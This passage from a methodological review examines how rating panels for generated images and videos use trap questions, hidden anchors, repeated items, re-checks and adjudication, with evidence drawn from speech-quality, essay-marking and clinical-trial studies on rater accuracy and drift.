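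The same anchor would be more useful on a panel with only three ratings per image. Anchors also matter more when the organiser pays per rating or uses individual scores, for example to train a model on each rater's choices.

If excluding bad sessions changes the average so little, any real gain of 0.03 from traps probably has another cause. Raters might look more carefully when they know that a trap may be coming.

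### Traps that change how people rate

An earlier experiment on speech gives this idea some support. In *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments* (Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues, 2015), 179 people used their phones to rate the sound quality of 200 recordings. The platform assigned each person to one of four groups. Everyone rated five recordings per job, and three of the groups also got a trap question.

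In the first kind of trap, a voice interrupted the recording, explained that the team wanted people to work conscientiously, and asked the rater to select a particular answer. In the second, the recording contained animal noises, and the rater had to name the animals immediately. In the third, raters heard the same noises but had to name all the animals at the end of the job, so anyone who hadn't been listening would need to go back through the recordings.

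| Trap | Correlation with laboratory | Responses rejected | Conditions in line with laboratory, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | none | 27 |
| Spoken message | 0.909 | 2 | 35 |
| Animals, named at once | 0.897 | 1 | 30 |
| Animals, named at the end | 0.909 | 46 | 30 |

(A condition here is a type of damage to the sound, such as background noise, and it counts as in line if the confidence intervals of the two averages overlap.)

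The spoken message did at least as well as the others on every measure, although the organisers rejected only two responses because of it. Removing two responses can't have made much difference to the averages of 200 recordings, so if the message helped, it did so by changing how people listened. Naderi and colleagues suggest that it made raters feel their work was valued. It may also have made them think somebody was checking, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The organisers rejected 46 responses because of the hardest trap, but the results were no more accurate than with the message, perhaps because some attentive listeners had forgotten an animal.

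All three kinds of trap moved the results in the expected direction, which is encouraging, but the evidence that any of them helped is weak. Naderi and colleagues report a significant difference between 27 and 35 conditions, out of 50, in line with the laboratory (p = 0.023). Treating the 27 as exactly known gives their chi-square of 5.15, but the 27 is itself subject to random error. An ordinary comparison of the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10. A paired test would be better still, because both groups rated the same 50 conditions, but the published totals are not enough to calculate one.

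Results from other speech tests are mixed too. Zequeira Jiménez (2018) reports that in a later study of voice likability, discarding all ratings from anyone who failed a trap question improved the results only slightly.

### Showing raters their mistakes

Organisers can use hidden anchors to detect a rater's mistakes, but the rater isn't told about them. Hettiachchi and colleagues tried anchors with feedback. Their raters, who had all already qualified for this kind of work, drew boxes around every face in a photograph. After an anchor, they saw the correct boxes next to their own and the number of faces they had missed.

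Accuracy was the area of overlap between a rater's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two covered, with a missed face scored as zero. It averaged 73.7% without anchors and 75.5% with regular anchors and feedback. Raters were also slightly faster with the anchors, taking 168 seconds per photograph instead of 183.

The researchers also tried paying in proportion to the number of faces, paying a bonus afterwards, splitting photographs into smaller jobs, and letting raters build on each other's work. None of these beat the ordinary task, and several did much worse. The bonus version scored 59.5%, perhaps because people didn't want to start a job with low guaranteed pay. Hutto's earlier comparison on Mechanical Turk also found little benefit from bonuses.

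The gain of 1.8 percentage points from basic feedback is small and less certain than the published p-value (below 0.01) suggests. Each version had its own pool of raters, and the ordinary one had only 24 people, so a few unusually good or bad raters could produce a difference of this size. Hettiachchi and colleagues got a larger improvement, with accuracy about 7.5% higher than without anchors. They tested people at the start as well as during the work, adapted the number of anchors, and attached warnings and bonuses to the results. Because they made these changes together, an organiser can't tell which ones to copy.

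Feedback would probably help image raters most with defects they overlook, such as a sixth finger, and much less with matters of taste. It also uses up anchors, because an item can't test a rater who has already seen the right answer, and that rater can tell others. An organiser with few anchors could use some openly for teaching and keep the rest hidden.

### Repeated items in three studies

Three large studies used repeated items to remove raters. *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality* (Ghadiyaram and Bovik, 2015) collected scores for the LIVE "in the wild" database of photographs taken with mobile devices. Ying and colleagues used both repeats and anchors in their study of video calls. *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) asked people how beautiful they found paintings, fashion photographs and landscape videos.

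| Study | Repeated items per rater | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ghadiyaram and Bovik | 5 of 43 | Scores more than 20 points apart (out of 100) on at least 3 of the 5 |
| Ying and colleagues | 5, in the second half of the task | Low correlation between the two halves |
| Hayashi and colleagues | 12 in each of the three categories | Average difference more than 2.5 standard deviations above the panel's mean |

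Ghadiyaram and Bovik based their 20-point limit on a pilot with 300 raters, in which different people's scores for the same photograph had a standard deviation of about 20. The limit is lenient because it lets a rater's two scores for a photograph differ about as much as two people's scores would. If a different rater gave the second set of scores, the two sets would still pass more than half the time, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. A rater who set the slider at random would fail about 75% of the time, but one who always set it to the same place would never fail.

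The study's rejection rules removed 134 people, under 2% of the raters, and left more than 8,100. With an average of 175 ratings per photograph, those 134 people can hardly have affected the scores. The final averages were very stable. When the researchers randomly split each photograph's raters into two halves, the halves' averages had a rank correlation of 0.99. But most of that stability comes from the number of ratings, and the researchers don't report the correlation without the exclusions.

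Ghadiyaram and Bovik also included five photographs from an older laboratory study to check the crowd as a whole. The crowd's average ratings for these photographs were, on average, within 4.65 points of the laboratory's. This suggests that the panel was reliable as a group, but averages over thousands of people are a poor check on any one rater.

Ying and colleagues chose repeated items whose scores differed widely from one another, because they judged raters by correlation, which means little if all the items are about equally good. But five items are too few. If a rater's true correlation is 0.8, the correlation measured on five items can easily fall anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. A strict cut-off would therefore remove many good raters, and a loose one would keep many bad ones.

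After the exclusions, Ying and colleagues split their raters into two random halves, with about 17 ratings per clip in each. The two halves' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.765, which they called a high degree of agreement. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this corresponds to a single-rater reliability of only about 0.16. The checks may have removed the worst raters, but those who stayed still agreed poorly on individual clips. The final scores are usable because each is based on 34 ratings.

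### Consistent raters who disagree with each other

Hayashi and colleagues kept 129 of 145 raters. They removed the other 16 for answering repeated items inconsistently, giving nearly everything the same score, or answering more than 20% of the items too fast (under 10 seconds for a picture or 30 for a video). Failing one criterion in one category was enough for removal. They don't report how many of the 16 failed on consistency, so the effect of the repeated items alone is unknown.

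The first two criteria complement each other. A rater who scores everything 4 is perfectly consistent on repeated items, so only the check for identical scores catches them. But both limits depend on the panel's own average and spread, so if all raters are equally careless, no one is removed. An organiser who wants a minimum standard has to set a fixed limit beforehand.

The 129 remaining raters were moderately consistent with themselves but agreed very little with each other. Their first and second scores for the same item correlated at 0.57 to 0.59, depending on the category, while the ICC between raters was only 0.19 to 0.24. Very roughly, a little over 20% of the variation in scores reflected raters' shared judgments of the items, 35% reflected lasting differences between raters, possibly in taste or severity, and just over 40% was random error.

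Repeated items, unlike measures of agreement, can help distinguish careless rating from consistent differences between raters, and this is their main advantage. From the ICC alone, an organiser might conclude that these raters were careless and replace them. The repeats show that much of the disagreement would return if the same people rated the same pictures again, which is probably what the organiser should expect for a question about beauty.

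### How memory makes raters look consistent

Raters can also look consistent because they remember their first answer. Ghadiyaram and Bovik's raters took a median of 4.37 minutes to score all 50 photographs, so most of them saw each repeated photograph twice within a few minutes. Generated images are often striking, which makes them easy to recognise after so short a time.

Suppose a rater recognises half the repeated items and deliberately gives them the same score as before. The squared differences between first and second scores are then half as large on average, and the organiser's estimate of the rater's random error is 29% too low. A scale from 1 to 100 reduces the problem slightly, since people may remember that they liked a picture but not that they gave it 73, whereas an approximate memory is enough to repeat a score on a five-point scale.

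The obvious remedy is to show the repeats on another day. Hayashi and colleagues' raters had up to two weeks for about 15 hours of work, so their repeats could be spaced days apart. After a longer gap, though, the two scores may also differ because the rater's standard has changed. An organiser can distinguish this from random error by checking the direction of the differences. Random error raises scores about as often as it lowers them, whereas a rater who has become stricter will mostly give lower scores the second time.

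### Anchors that raters recognise or share

Hidden anchors only work as intended while raters can't recognise them. Reference scores are expensive, so organisers make few anchors and show each to many people. Checco and colleagues found that raters who pool their knowledge can work out which items are likely to be anchors. In simulations based on records of real crowd jobs, such raters could skip about half the questions in one job and still stay above the platform's 70% accuracy limit. The risk depends on how many raters take part, and when only a tenth shared information, they saved almost no time.

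Those simulations assumed that people would use the knowledge to avoid work. Checco and colleagues then told real raters which questions were anchors. The task was to decide whether a customer's review of a shoe or garment complained about its size or fit. Raters spent more time on the marked questions, but they did not neglect the rest. Their overall accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for raters who didn't know which questions were anchors. The researchers suggest that raters were less anxious when they knew which questions were checks.

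These results do not show that revealing anchors improves ratings. The uninformed raters got 66% of the ordinary questions right, although people in a pilot had averaged about 90% on them. The informed raters got 89%, no better than the pilot, so the comparison group may have been unusually weak. The informed raters also knew that the organiser had given them the information, so they had less reason to think poor work would go unnoticed.

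Checco and colleagues considered several defences. Making more anchors helps, but in their example, raising the share of anchors from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the ratings. Showing the least-used anchors first made almost no difference. Using new anchors every time would be ideal, and software can generate them for some tasks, but nobody can yet do this reliably for flaws such as a badly drawn hand. Keeping the same raters for longer also helps, because fewer people then see each anchor.

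Strangers sharing answers is less of a problem in a small fixed panel, but its members can run out of new anchors. Someone who scores 30 images a day, three of them anchors, gets through a set of 60 anchors in 20 working days. The organiser then has to reuse anchors or make new ones. Image models also change quickly, so an anchor from a two-year-old model may look so different from the current images that raters recognise it as an anchor at once, even if they have never seen it before.

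### Obvious anchors and harder ones

Organisers of generated-image panels often choose anchors with obvious answers. In *Finding the Subjective Truth*, Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen (2024) collected more than two million votes on pairs of images from four models, including DALL-E 3 and Flux.1. The 144,292 participants, who voted on their phones, were also given checks, which were comparisons with a deliberately obvious answer. Failing one could lead to a review or disqualification. When participants judged which image matched the caption better, each session had one check and one real comparison.

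These items have reference answers, but in practice they work like trap questions. A person who can see that a picture of a dog doesn't match a caption about a giraffe may still miss a shadow that falls the wrong way. Such checks may be enough with 26 votes per comparison, but Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen didn't run a version without them, so we can't tell how much the checks contributed.

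Organisers tend to choose easy anchors partly on purpose. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which concerns preferences between chatbot answers, proposes choosing questions whose right answer is highly certain. This is sensible if raters can lose money or their place on the panel for a wrong answer, because punishing them over a debatable question would be unfair. An organiser can use both obvious and harder anchors if they have different consequences. Failing several obvious anchors is a good reason to discard a session. Harder anchors can show which defects a rater overlooks, or whether the rater is more severe than the rest of the panel, without putting anyone's place at risk.

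### When software gives the answers

All these checks are based on the assumption that a person is answering. Otani and colleagues suspected automated submissions in their comparison of entry filters, and Pei and Yue (2022) describe a 2020 finding that software could answer attention checks in surveys. AI models can now read an instruction inside a picture and follow it, so passing a trap question is no longer good evidence that a human looked at the image. Passing an obvious anchor item is hardly better evidence, since a model that can describe a picture can also detect a mismatch between the picture and its caption.

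Repeated items don't help detect automated answers either, because software can easily be more consistent than a person. Automated answers may even raise inter-rater reliability. Suppose five people have an average pairwise correlation of 0.40, and three of them start submitting the same AI model's answers. Three of the ten pairs now agree perfectly. If the model agrees with the other two people as well as they agree with each other, the average rises to 0.58, even though only two people are still giving their own ratings.

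Sudden near-perfect agreement between particular raters is therefore a warning sign. Pei and Yue also present a way to judge raters by fine details of their behaviour during the task, which could show things that the answers don't. Harder anchors may still catch some automated answers if they contain defects that people notice and models overlook, but the organiser would have to retest these anchors whenever a better model came out. A fixed panel of known people who rate under supervision depends much less on such tests.

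## What published image and video panels report

Few panel organisers run experiments on their own quality checks, but some describe the checks in a paper. These descriptions show which checks panels use and how well their raters agree, but seldom whether the checks caused the agreement.

### What papers leave out

In 2023, Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, mostly from the main computer vision conferences of the previous six years. Of the 20 that used human raters, 18 gave the number of images, but only four gave the number of ratings per image, and none reported agreement between raters. Most also left out how raters were selected and how much they were paid.

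Readers can't tell how far to trust an average unless they know how many ratings went into it. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.3, the average of three has a reliability of 0.56 and the average of 20 has 0.90. In many papers, raters also saw fewer than 100 images per model, whereas Otani and colleagues needed more than 500 to get a stable ranking of the models on everyday scenes.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same in 2024, when they surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Of these, 44 used only automated evaluation. Most of the other 45 relied on raters the researchers recruited themselves, but only eight papers described training such raters, and only two used agreement between raters to check quality. Some teams may have calculated agreement without reporting it, but readers can't tell which.

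Both surveys end before the image and video models of 2025 and 2026. Several newer papers describe their panels' checks in far more detail, but they aren't a random sample, so they don't show that practice in general has improved.

### Six panels compared

The table covers four panels from earlier sections and two new ones. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had 15 people score generated videos from 1 to 5 for visual quality, match to the prompt and physical plausibility. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that combine several reference pictures into a new image, had five people answer yes/no checklists about 800 images. A dash means the published protocol doesn't describe that step.

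| Panel | Entry test | Hidden items | Re-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Test against reference scores | – | Review of gaps above one point | Alpha 0.72 |
| *TIQA* | 8 of 10 correct | Control question in each batch | – | None given |
| He and colleagues | Practice rounds with feedback | – | Audit of 10–20% of the work | Alpha 0.78 to 0.92, on 60 videos |
| *UHD-IQA* (photographs) | Hidden test items, 13 of 25 passed | Test items, and every photograph repeated | – | Correlation of 0.87 between groups of five |
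| *Evaluating the Evaluators* | Professional experience | – | At least three reviewers per item | No scores to compare |
| *MDMR-Bench* | – | – | – | Alpha 0.88 |

The last column mixes different measures, scales and numbers of raters, so it can't be used to rank the panels. It also shows no sign that agreement is higher with more checks. The *MDMR-Bench* protocol describes none of the checks in the table, but its panel's alpha is among the highest.

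### A crowd of thousands and a panel of ten

*TIQA* relied mainly on a large number of ratings, with about 4,500 people giving over 500,000 scores to 10,000 pieces of lettering cut out of generated images. Candidates first took a ten-item exam whose reference scores were spread evenly over the scale. After that, a batch of answers was accepted only if the rater had "correctly answered one of the quality-control questions" mixed into it.

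This wording leaves it unclear how strict the check is. With one control question per batch and six possible scores, someone clicking at random would pass 17% of the time. With three control questions per batch and only one right answer needed, they would pass 42% of the time. If there were only one question, someone who is right 80% of the time, the pass mark for the exam, would also fail the check on a fifth of their batches.

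Each item in *TIQA* has 50 ratings. The organisers dropped the five lowest and the five highest and averaged the other 40. If five careless raters gave a 0 to lettering that everyone else scored 4, the plain average would be 3.6, but the trimmed average would be 4. With so many ratings, the averages can be reliable even if individual raters aren't. The paper refers readers to an appendix for inter-rater agreement, but the appendix gives no figure, so another organiser can't work out whether ten ratings would have been enough.

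*TIQA* also tested whether raters followed the instruction to judge the look of the letters and ignore their meaning. It generated images of the word "world", the scrambled "wrodl" and the nonsense word "wuzxh", using the same prompt apart from the word, and compared the scores for images in which text-recognition software read exactly the intended letters. The three sets of scores largely overlapped, so raters don't seem to have marked lettering down for being nonsense. With five images from each of five models, there were at most 25 images per word, too few to rule out a small effect. This kind of check is useful because it needs no reference scores. An organiser could use it to test whether raters mark down the image quality of a picture that is sharp but factually wrong.

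*UHD-IQA* used ten raters instead of thousands. Its hidden test had hundreds of items and required an accuracy above 70% and a rank correlation above 0.75 with the reference scores. Of the 13 freelancers who passed, two didn't finish the work and the organisers removed a third for unreliable performance during the main study.

The remaining ten rated all 6,073 photographs twice. The organisers divided the photographs into 61 batches and put at least 30 other batches between the two showings of each batch, which meant a gap of at least a few days. Raters are much less likely to remember their first ratings after such a gap than when items repeat within one session. For the 900 photographs in the test set, the average ratings from the two rounds had a rank correlation of 0.93 and typically differed by 3 points out of 100.

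That correlation shows that the panel as a whole was consistent, but not that its members agreed. The same ten people supplied both averages, so any lasting personal tastes affected both. Comparing the averages of two separate groups of five avoids this and gave a correlation of 0.87. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies a reliability of about 0.57 for one person's average of two ratings.

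### Random and targeted re-checks

Organisers can re-check finished work at random or where errors seem likely. He and colleagues spot-checked 10–20% of the work in periodic audits, including both the scores and the short comments that raters had to write. The final collection has 27,168 videos, so this amounts to several thousand checks, far more than most panels can manage. Organisers can estimate the error rate of the whole batch from a random sample, but He and colleagues don't report how many errors the audits found.

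Yu and colleagues had three people independently score each image on image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction. All three gave the same score in 57.0% of cases, and their highest and lowest scores were one point apart in another 30.2%. Only the remaining 12.8%, with gaps of two points or more, went to review and adjudication. This concentrates effort on clear disagreements, but it misses mistakes that all three raters share.

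Suppose three people answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, each with 90% accuracy and independent errors. They disagree on about 270 questions, which include all but one of the 28 that the majority gets wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements can therefore find almost every error while checking about a quarter of the questions. Now suppose the three also share a false belief, such as that every torii is red, and it affects another 50 questions. They agree on all 50, so none would be reviewed. A random 20% sample of agreements would include about ten of the 50, but the checker would recognize the errors only if they knew that some torii aren't red. A panel with enough resources should therefore review its disagreements and a small random sample of its agreements.

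*EvalMuse-40K* (2024), a set of 40,000 generated images from 20 models, used another kind of targeted re-check. When an image's three scores for how well it matched its prompt differed by two points or more, the organisers collected three more. If all six scores are averaged, the gap between the highest and lowest can't shrink, but the random error of the average falls by 29%.

*EvalMuse-40K* reports that re-rating further reduced disagreement, but some reduction would happen by chance even if no rater improved. Suppose all images are equally hard, and 13% get a gap of two points or more by chance. If three new people score those images, only 13% of them will show such a gap again. Keeping only the new scores would therefore reduce the share of all images with large gaps from 13% to under 2%. If most of the large gaps return in the second round, the images or the rubric are probably ambiguous,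 and more ratings will not settle the right score.

### Reviewing a score or giving a new one

The checker can either review the first score and approve or correct it, or rate the image again without seeing that score. Rating again is the more demanding test, and clinical trials use a version of it. Reviewing is quicker, but a checker who would have given a 4 may well leave a 3 unchanged.

Each pair of Yu and colleagues' three raters gave exactly the same score in about 67–71% of cases. If one rater in a pair had instead reviewed the other's scores and objected only to gaps of two points or more, the approval rate would have been between 87% and 96%. An approval rate of 90% is therefore compatible with frequent smaller disagreements.

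*Evaluating the Evaluators* makes it possible to compare reviewed answers with independent ones, which is rare. Its 15 specialists wrote multiple-choice questions about images instead of scoring them. They also supplied the right answer to each question, such as whether a hand is deformed. At least three other specialists then checked whether each question made sense, whether the image supported the answer, and whether only one option was right. Questions that failed went back for revision, and the team settled the remaining disagreements together.

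Five experts who had played no part in this process then answered a sample of the questions. On those about visual quality, each expert chose the official answer 65–66% of the time, compared with 35% expected from guessing. So even after three reviews and adjudication, each disagreed with about a third of the official answers. This doesn't show that the official answers are wrong, because the same experts got only 63–68% right on real-or-generated questions, where the origin of the image settles the answer.

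Some evidence suggests that the official answers follow a consistent standard. After training on other questions from the same collection, one AI model's accuracy on the quality questions rose from 73% to 80%, which would be unlikely if the answers were arbitrary. The 15 specialists may have developed a shared standard of their own that outside experts didn't know. The model may also have learned patterns in how the specialists worded right and wrong options.

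The reviews can't have been very long. The team paid about $10 an hour and a total of $15,000, which comes to about 1,500 hours. People had to write about 12,400 of the 18,000 questions, since software derived the real-or-generated ones from the images' origins. If the total covers all the work, each question that people wrote took about seven minutes, split between one writer and at least three reviewers, or under two minutes per person on average.

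### What happens to work that fails

*TIQA* discarded batches of scores that failed a check, which suits a crowd because replacing one person's answers is cheap. On Spiliopoulou and colleagues' text panel, other team members redid the work, which costs more but gives the affected items new scores.

He and colleagues sent inconsistent work back to the same raters, with feedback, for revision. Feedback can correct a misunderstanding before it spoils the rest of a rater's work. But once raters know what the auditor objected to, their new scores are no longer independent. They may change the scores the auditor mentioned and leave similar mistakes elsewhere. Agreement calculated from the revised scores will partly reflect how well raters follow corrections. It is safer to give the feedback, have somebody else redo the failed batch, and judge the original rater on new images.

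An organiser should also keep the original scores after replacing them, since nobody can otherwise calculate how much the panel disagreed or tell whether a rater had been drifting for weeks.

### Agreement before and after adjudication

Inter-rater reliability measures how far people agree when they score on their own, so it has to be calculated from scores given before adjudication. Yu and colleagues used the initial scores, and their figures let readers estimate how much difference this made.

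When three scores are one point apart, as in 3, 3, 4, two of the three pairs differ by 1, so the average squared difference is 2/3. Suppose every larger gap looks like 2, 3, 4, for which the average squared difference is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The observed disagreement is then

$$D_o = 0.302 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.128 \times 2 = 0.457$$

Yu and colleagues' alpha of 0.717 implies an expected disagreement $D_e$ of 0.457/0.283 = 1.62. (They don't say which version of alpha they used, but it can't be the one that treats scores as mere labels. With this pattern of gaps, that version could not exceed 0.64.)

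Now suppose that the adjudicator replaces 2, 3, 4 with 3, 3, 3, and does the same for every other large gap. These images no longer contribute anything to $D_o$, which drops to 0.201. The spread of all the scores also shrinks a little, and $D_e$ with it, to about 1.45. Alpha is now

$$1 - \frac{0.201}{1.45} = 0.86$$

The raters' original scores have not changed, but alpha has risen from the range that social scientists accept only for tentative conclusions to well above the usual threshold of 0.8. If the adjudicator also settled the one-point gaps, alpha would be exactly 1, no matter how much the raters had originally disagreed.

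Adjudication may well improve the final scores, particularly if one rater noticed a defect that the others overlooked. Yu and colleagues fixed their review rules before the formal rating began, so nobody could decide case by case which disagreements to settle. But adjudication has to be judged by whether it makes the scores more accurate, not by whether it increases agreement. An organiser could have a second adjudicator settle a sample of the same disagreements without seeing the first one's decisions. If the two often reach different scores, adjudication is mostly replacing the opinions of three raters with the opinion of one adjudicator.

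He and colleagues set the final scores by comparing each rater's scores with those of an AI model, which scored each video after reading the rater's comments but not the scores. If the two scores differed by no more than one point, the human score stood. If they differed by two, He and colleagues averaged them. If they differed by three or more, the whole video was scored again, up to three times. He and colleagues discarded fewer than 10% of the videos.

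Among the 14,853 scores with published differences, 13.9% were two points apart and 2.6% were further apart. So roughly one score in seven was due to become a mixture of a person's judgment and a model's. The published alphas measure agreement between people. They don't measure the reliability of the mixed scores, and they can't show whether the discarded videos were bad data or just hard cases.

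### Software that makes suggestions to every rater

Raters can also lose some independence before any review takes place. Yu and colleagues' raters couldn't see one another's scores, but all of them could see an AI judge's findings about the image. They state that the ratings were independent of each other but not of the judge. Seeing the same findings can make the three raters' scores agree more, whether the judge is right or wrong. If it points out a distorted hand, all three are more likely to mark it down, and if it wrongly approves one, all three may overlook it.

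*ImagenWorld* (2026) used 22 raters, mostly graduate students. Software first listed possible defects in each image, and the raters ticked those they thought were present. They could add others by typing a description or drawing a box.

Such lists save time and can draw attention to defects that people would miss, but raters may stop looking for anything else. Suppose that, without a list, each rater notices a certain defect 60% of the time. Two raters then give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If they get a list that omits this defect, and trust it so much that each notices the defect only 20% of the time, they give the same answer 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). Agreement has risen even though each rater finds the defect only a third as often. An organiser can test for this by hiding the list on a random selection of images and comparing how many known defects raters find with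 and without it.

*ImagenWorld* also limited raters to 200 items a week. At 30 to 90 seconds each, that is 1.7 to 5 hours of work. *Evaluating the Evaluators* allowed 30 images a day, or about 150 in a five-day week. The limits are similar probably more because of a shared sense of what is reasonable than because of any measurement. Comparing accuracy on anchor items early and late in a session would show whether a limit is low enough.

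### Where high agreement comes from

A panel's agreement depends on its rubric, its images and its raters, and the published figure doesn't separate their effects. *MDMR-Bench* reports an alpha of 0.88 over 5,924 checklist decisions without mentioning an entry test. Its five raters may have been unusually good, but they also answered about seven narrow yes/no questions per image and could look at all the reference pictures, which leaves less room for opinion than a five-point score. Yu and colleagues' five raters had an alpha of 0.77, but they judged pass/fail statements that required factual knowledge, so the two figures don't show which panel had better raters.

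*UHD-IQA* shows particularly clearly how the choice of images affects rank correlation. Its organisers deliberately chose a test set with a wide range of quality and a validation set with a somewhat narrower range. The same people rated both sets in the same study. Between groups of five raters, the rank correlation was 0.87 on the test set and 0.81 on the validation set, but the typical difference between the groups' averages was practically the same, at 5.5 and 5.4 points out of 100. The correlation was higher on the test set because its photographs were easier to put in order, not because the raters were more precise.

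The high alphas in He and colleagues' study probably come partly from the same effect. Their videos came from more than 20 models, ranging from early ones that made tiny, crude clips to recent ones such as Sora and Kling. Raters saw ten videos in a row for the same prompt, from a mix of weak and strong models, and knew that the quality varied. Such a mix makes scoring easier and spreads out the scores. On physical plausibility, some raters' scores were at least two points apart for 17% of the videos in one trial and 20% in another, compared with 12.8% of Yu and colleagues' cases. But the alphas were 0.83 and 0.81, higher than Yu and colleagues' 0.72. The number of raters per video may have differed, which also affects how often large gaps occur.

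Each of those trials had only 30 videos, so the agreement rates are imprecise. If all scores are within a point of each other on 24 of 30 videos, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Together the two trials covered 60 videos, equal to about 0.2% of the final collection's size. Unless the organisers repeated such trials throughout the work, it is also unclear whether agreement lasted.

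Percent agreement can be high by chance. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, raters answered yes or no to whether an image matched its prompt and whether it was of good quality, and they were unanimous on 80.3% of images. If three people had rated each image and 90% of all answers had been yes, they would have been unanimous 73% of the time by chance. If half the answers had been yes, that figure would have been 25%. Without the share of yes answers, a reader can't tell whether 80.3% is excellent or barely better than chance.

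An organiser has to change one thing at a time to find out what produced the agreement. Eldesokey and colleagues varied only the form of the question. A similar comparison for an entry test or a re-check needn't cover the whole collection. If a company adds a qualification test in March, the new panel can rate 200 images that the old panel scored in February, mixed in with its current work. Comparing how well each panel agreed on those 200 removes the effect of new images, though the old panel will also have had less time to practise.

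If organisers published every individual score with an anonymous code for each rater, instead of a single alpha, readers could calculate agreement separately for easy and hard images, or check whether one person caused most of the disagreement. Otani and colleagues released the ratings for each image from their evaluation and a template for reporting how a panel worked.

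## Drift and recertification in exam marking and clinical trials

Most of the evidence on rater drift, and nearly all of it on recertification, comes from essay marking and clinical trials, because exam boards and trials keep raters for months or years and check them against reference scores throughout. Most studies using image panels finish within weeks and report a single agreement figure, so readers can't tell whether the raters' standards changed during the work.

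### How long a good calibration result lasts

Raters who score essays for the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admissions test for graduate schools, have to do well on a calibration set before they start. ETS, which runs the GRE, has studied how well this works.

Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, had 45 raters score 75 essays as a calibration set and then another 100 as if in ordinary work. All the essays had vetted reference scores. Raters who were accurate on the calibration set also tended to be accurate on the 100 essays, and longer calibration sets predicted later accuracy better. Still, a set of ten essays classified 87% of the raters (about 39 of 45) the same way as the full 75.

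Whether 87% is good depends on how many raters passed the long test. If 80% passed, admitting everyone without a test would match the long test's result for 80% of raters.

Ricker-Pedley also tried requiring raters to give no score far from the reference. With this rule, calibration results were more closely related to later accuracy, but the short tests classified raters much less well. Chance could explain this. A rater who makes a bad mistake on 1% of essays has a 90% chance of scoring ten essays without one, but only a 47% chance of scoring 75 without one, so the short and long tests will often give different results for that rater.

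The 100 essays followed the calibration set within one study, so they don't show how long a good calibration result remains informative. Wendler, Glazer and Cline (2019) studied this in *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test*, with 46 experienced raters who each scored up to 630 essays. The effect of first-day calibration lasted through at least three scoring days. They concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

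On an image panel that rates 30 images a day, doing a ten-image calibration set every third day instead of daily would cut the extra work from a third of the rating load to a ninth. However, new raters may forget the standard faster than the experienced ones in this study. Wendler and colleagues also note that accuracy may depend on the type of essay question, and that their essays didn't have the usual mix of scores.

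Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, found that raters in real GRE scoring were less accurate after longer gaps between scoring days. This is only a correlation, and raters who score rarely may differ from the others in other ways, but forgetting is a plausible explanation. Together, the two findings suggest that it makes more sense to calibrate raters when they return from a break than every morning.

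### Hidden checks on 1,329 raters

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (Palermo, 2022) is the largest study of rater accuracy. It uses data from tests that about 1.7 million US school students took in 2017. The 1,329 raters scored short written answers from 0 to 2. About one answer in twenty was an anchor item with an expert's reference score, which gave 644,670 checks, or about 485 per rater.

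To qualify, raters had to get at least seven out of ten answers right on one of two test sets, without being two points off on any answer in that set. Their test results only slightly predicted their later accuracy. In the actual work, scores were off by about 0.16 points on average. Each extra percentage point on the qualification test reduced that error by less than 0.001 points, so a rater who got everything right would be less than 0.03 points more accurate than one who got 70%. Raters who were two points off on any test answer were later off by 0.02 points more than others with the same test accuracy.

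The test probably matters more than these figures suggest, because people who failed it never scored anything and aren't in the data. The test was also lenient. A candidate who is right 60% of the time has a 62% chance of passing at least one of the two sets, if we ignore the rule about two-point errors.

Palermo found no effect of experience, education or current work as a teacher, though the intervals allow for a small one. Raters with nine or more earlier projects could have been from 0.027 points more accurate than new raters to 0.005 points less accurate. A 0.027-point benefit would be about as large as that of a perfect qualification result. Still, this is weak support for hiring image raters based on their CVs.

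Differences between raters explained only 3% of the variation in accuracy, while differences between the answers explained 22%. Palermo therefore suggests spending money on the answers that are hard to score rather than on selecting raters. But the raters differed more than the 3% implies. The variance between them was 0.004, a standard deviation of about 0.06 points. A rater one standard deviation worse than average was off by about 0.23 points, while a rater one standard deviation better than average was off by only 0.10. The percentage is small mainly because any single score is either right or wrong, and much of that is due to chance.

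On average, raters became neither more nor less accurate over the weeks, but individual raters changed both from day to day and over the whole period. These changes cancelled out, so an organiser watching only the panel's average would have missed them.

These raters also worked under constant supervision. Two people independently scored 15% of the answers, and team leaders used the results to decide whose work to re-check and who needed feedback. The study therefore shows that a closely monitored workforce can keep its standard for several weeks, but not whether it would have done so without the monitoring.

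Small changes in severity can build up over several years. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises a study in which Palermo and two colleagues at the company, which scores exams, compared three successive years of tests. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly more severe on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales that ran over 432 to 582 points.

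That is reassuring for students. Their results combine many questions, including some that a computer can mark, and opposite shifts in marking partly cancel. But an image panel often reports realism or prompt match separately, so a shift on that criterion directly changes the result.

### Retraining and feedback

Raters who have drifted may need more training. In *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training* (Choi and Wolfe, 2020), new essay raters became more accurate with experience, though at different rates. An additional training session with a mentor then raised accuracy by about 6% on calibration essays, and by less on the essays used to monitor raters during actual scoring.

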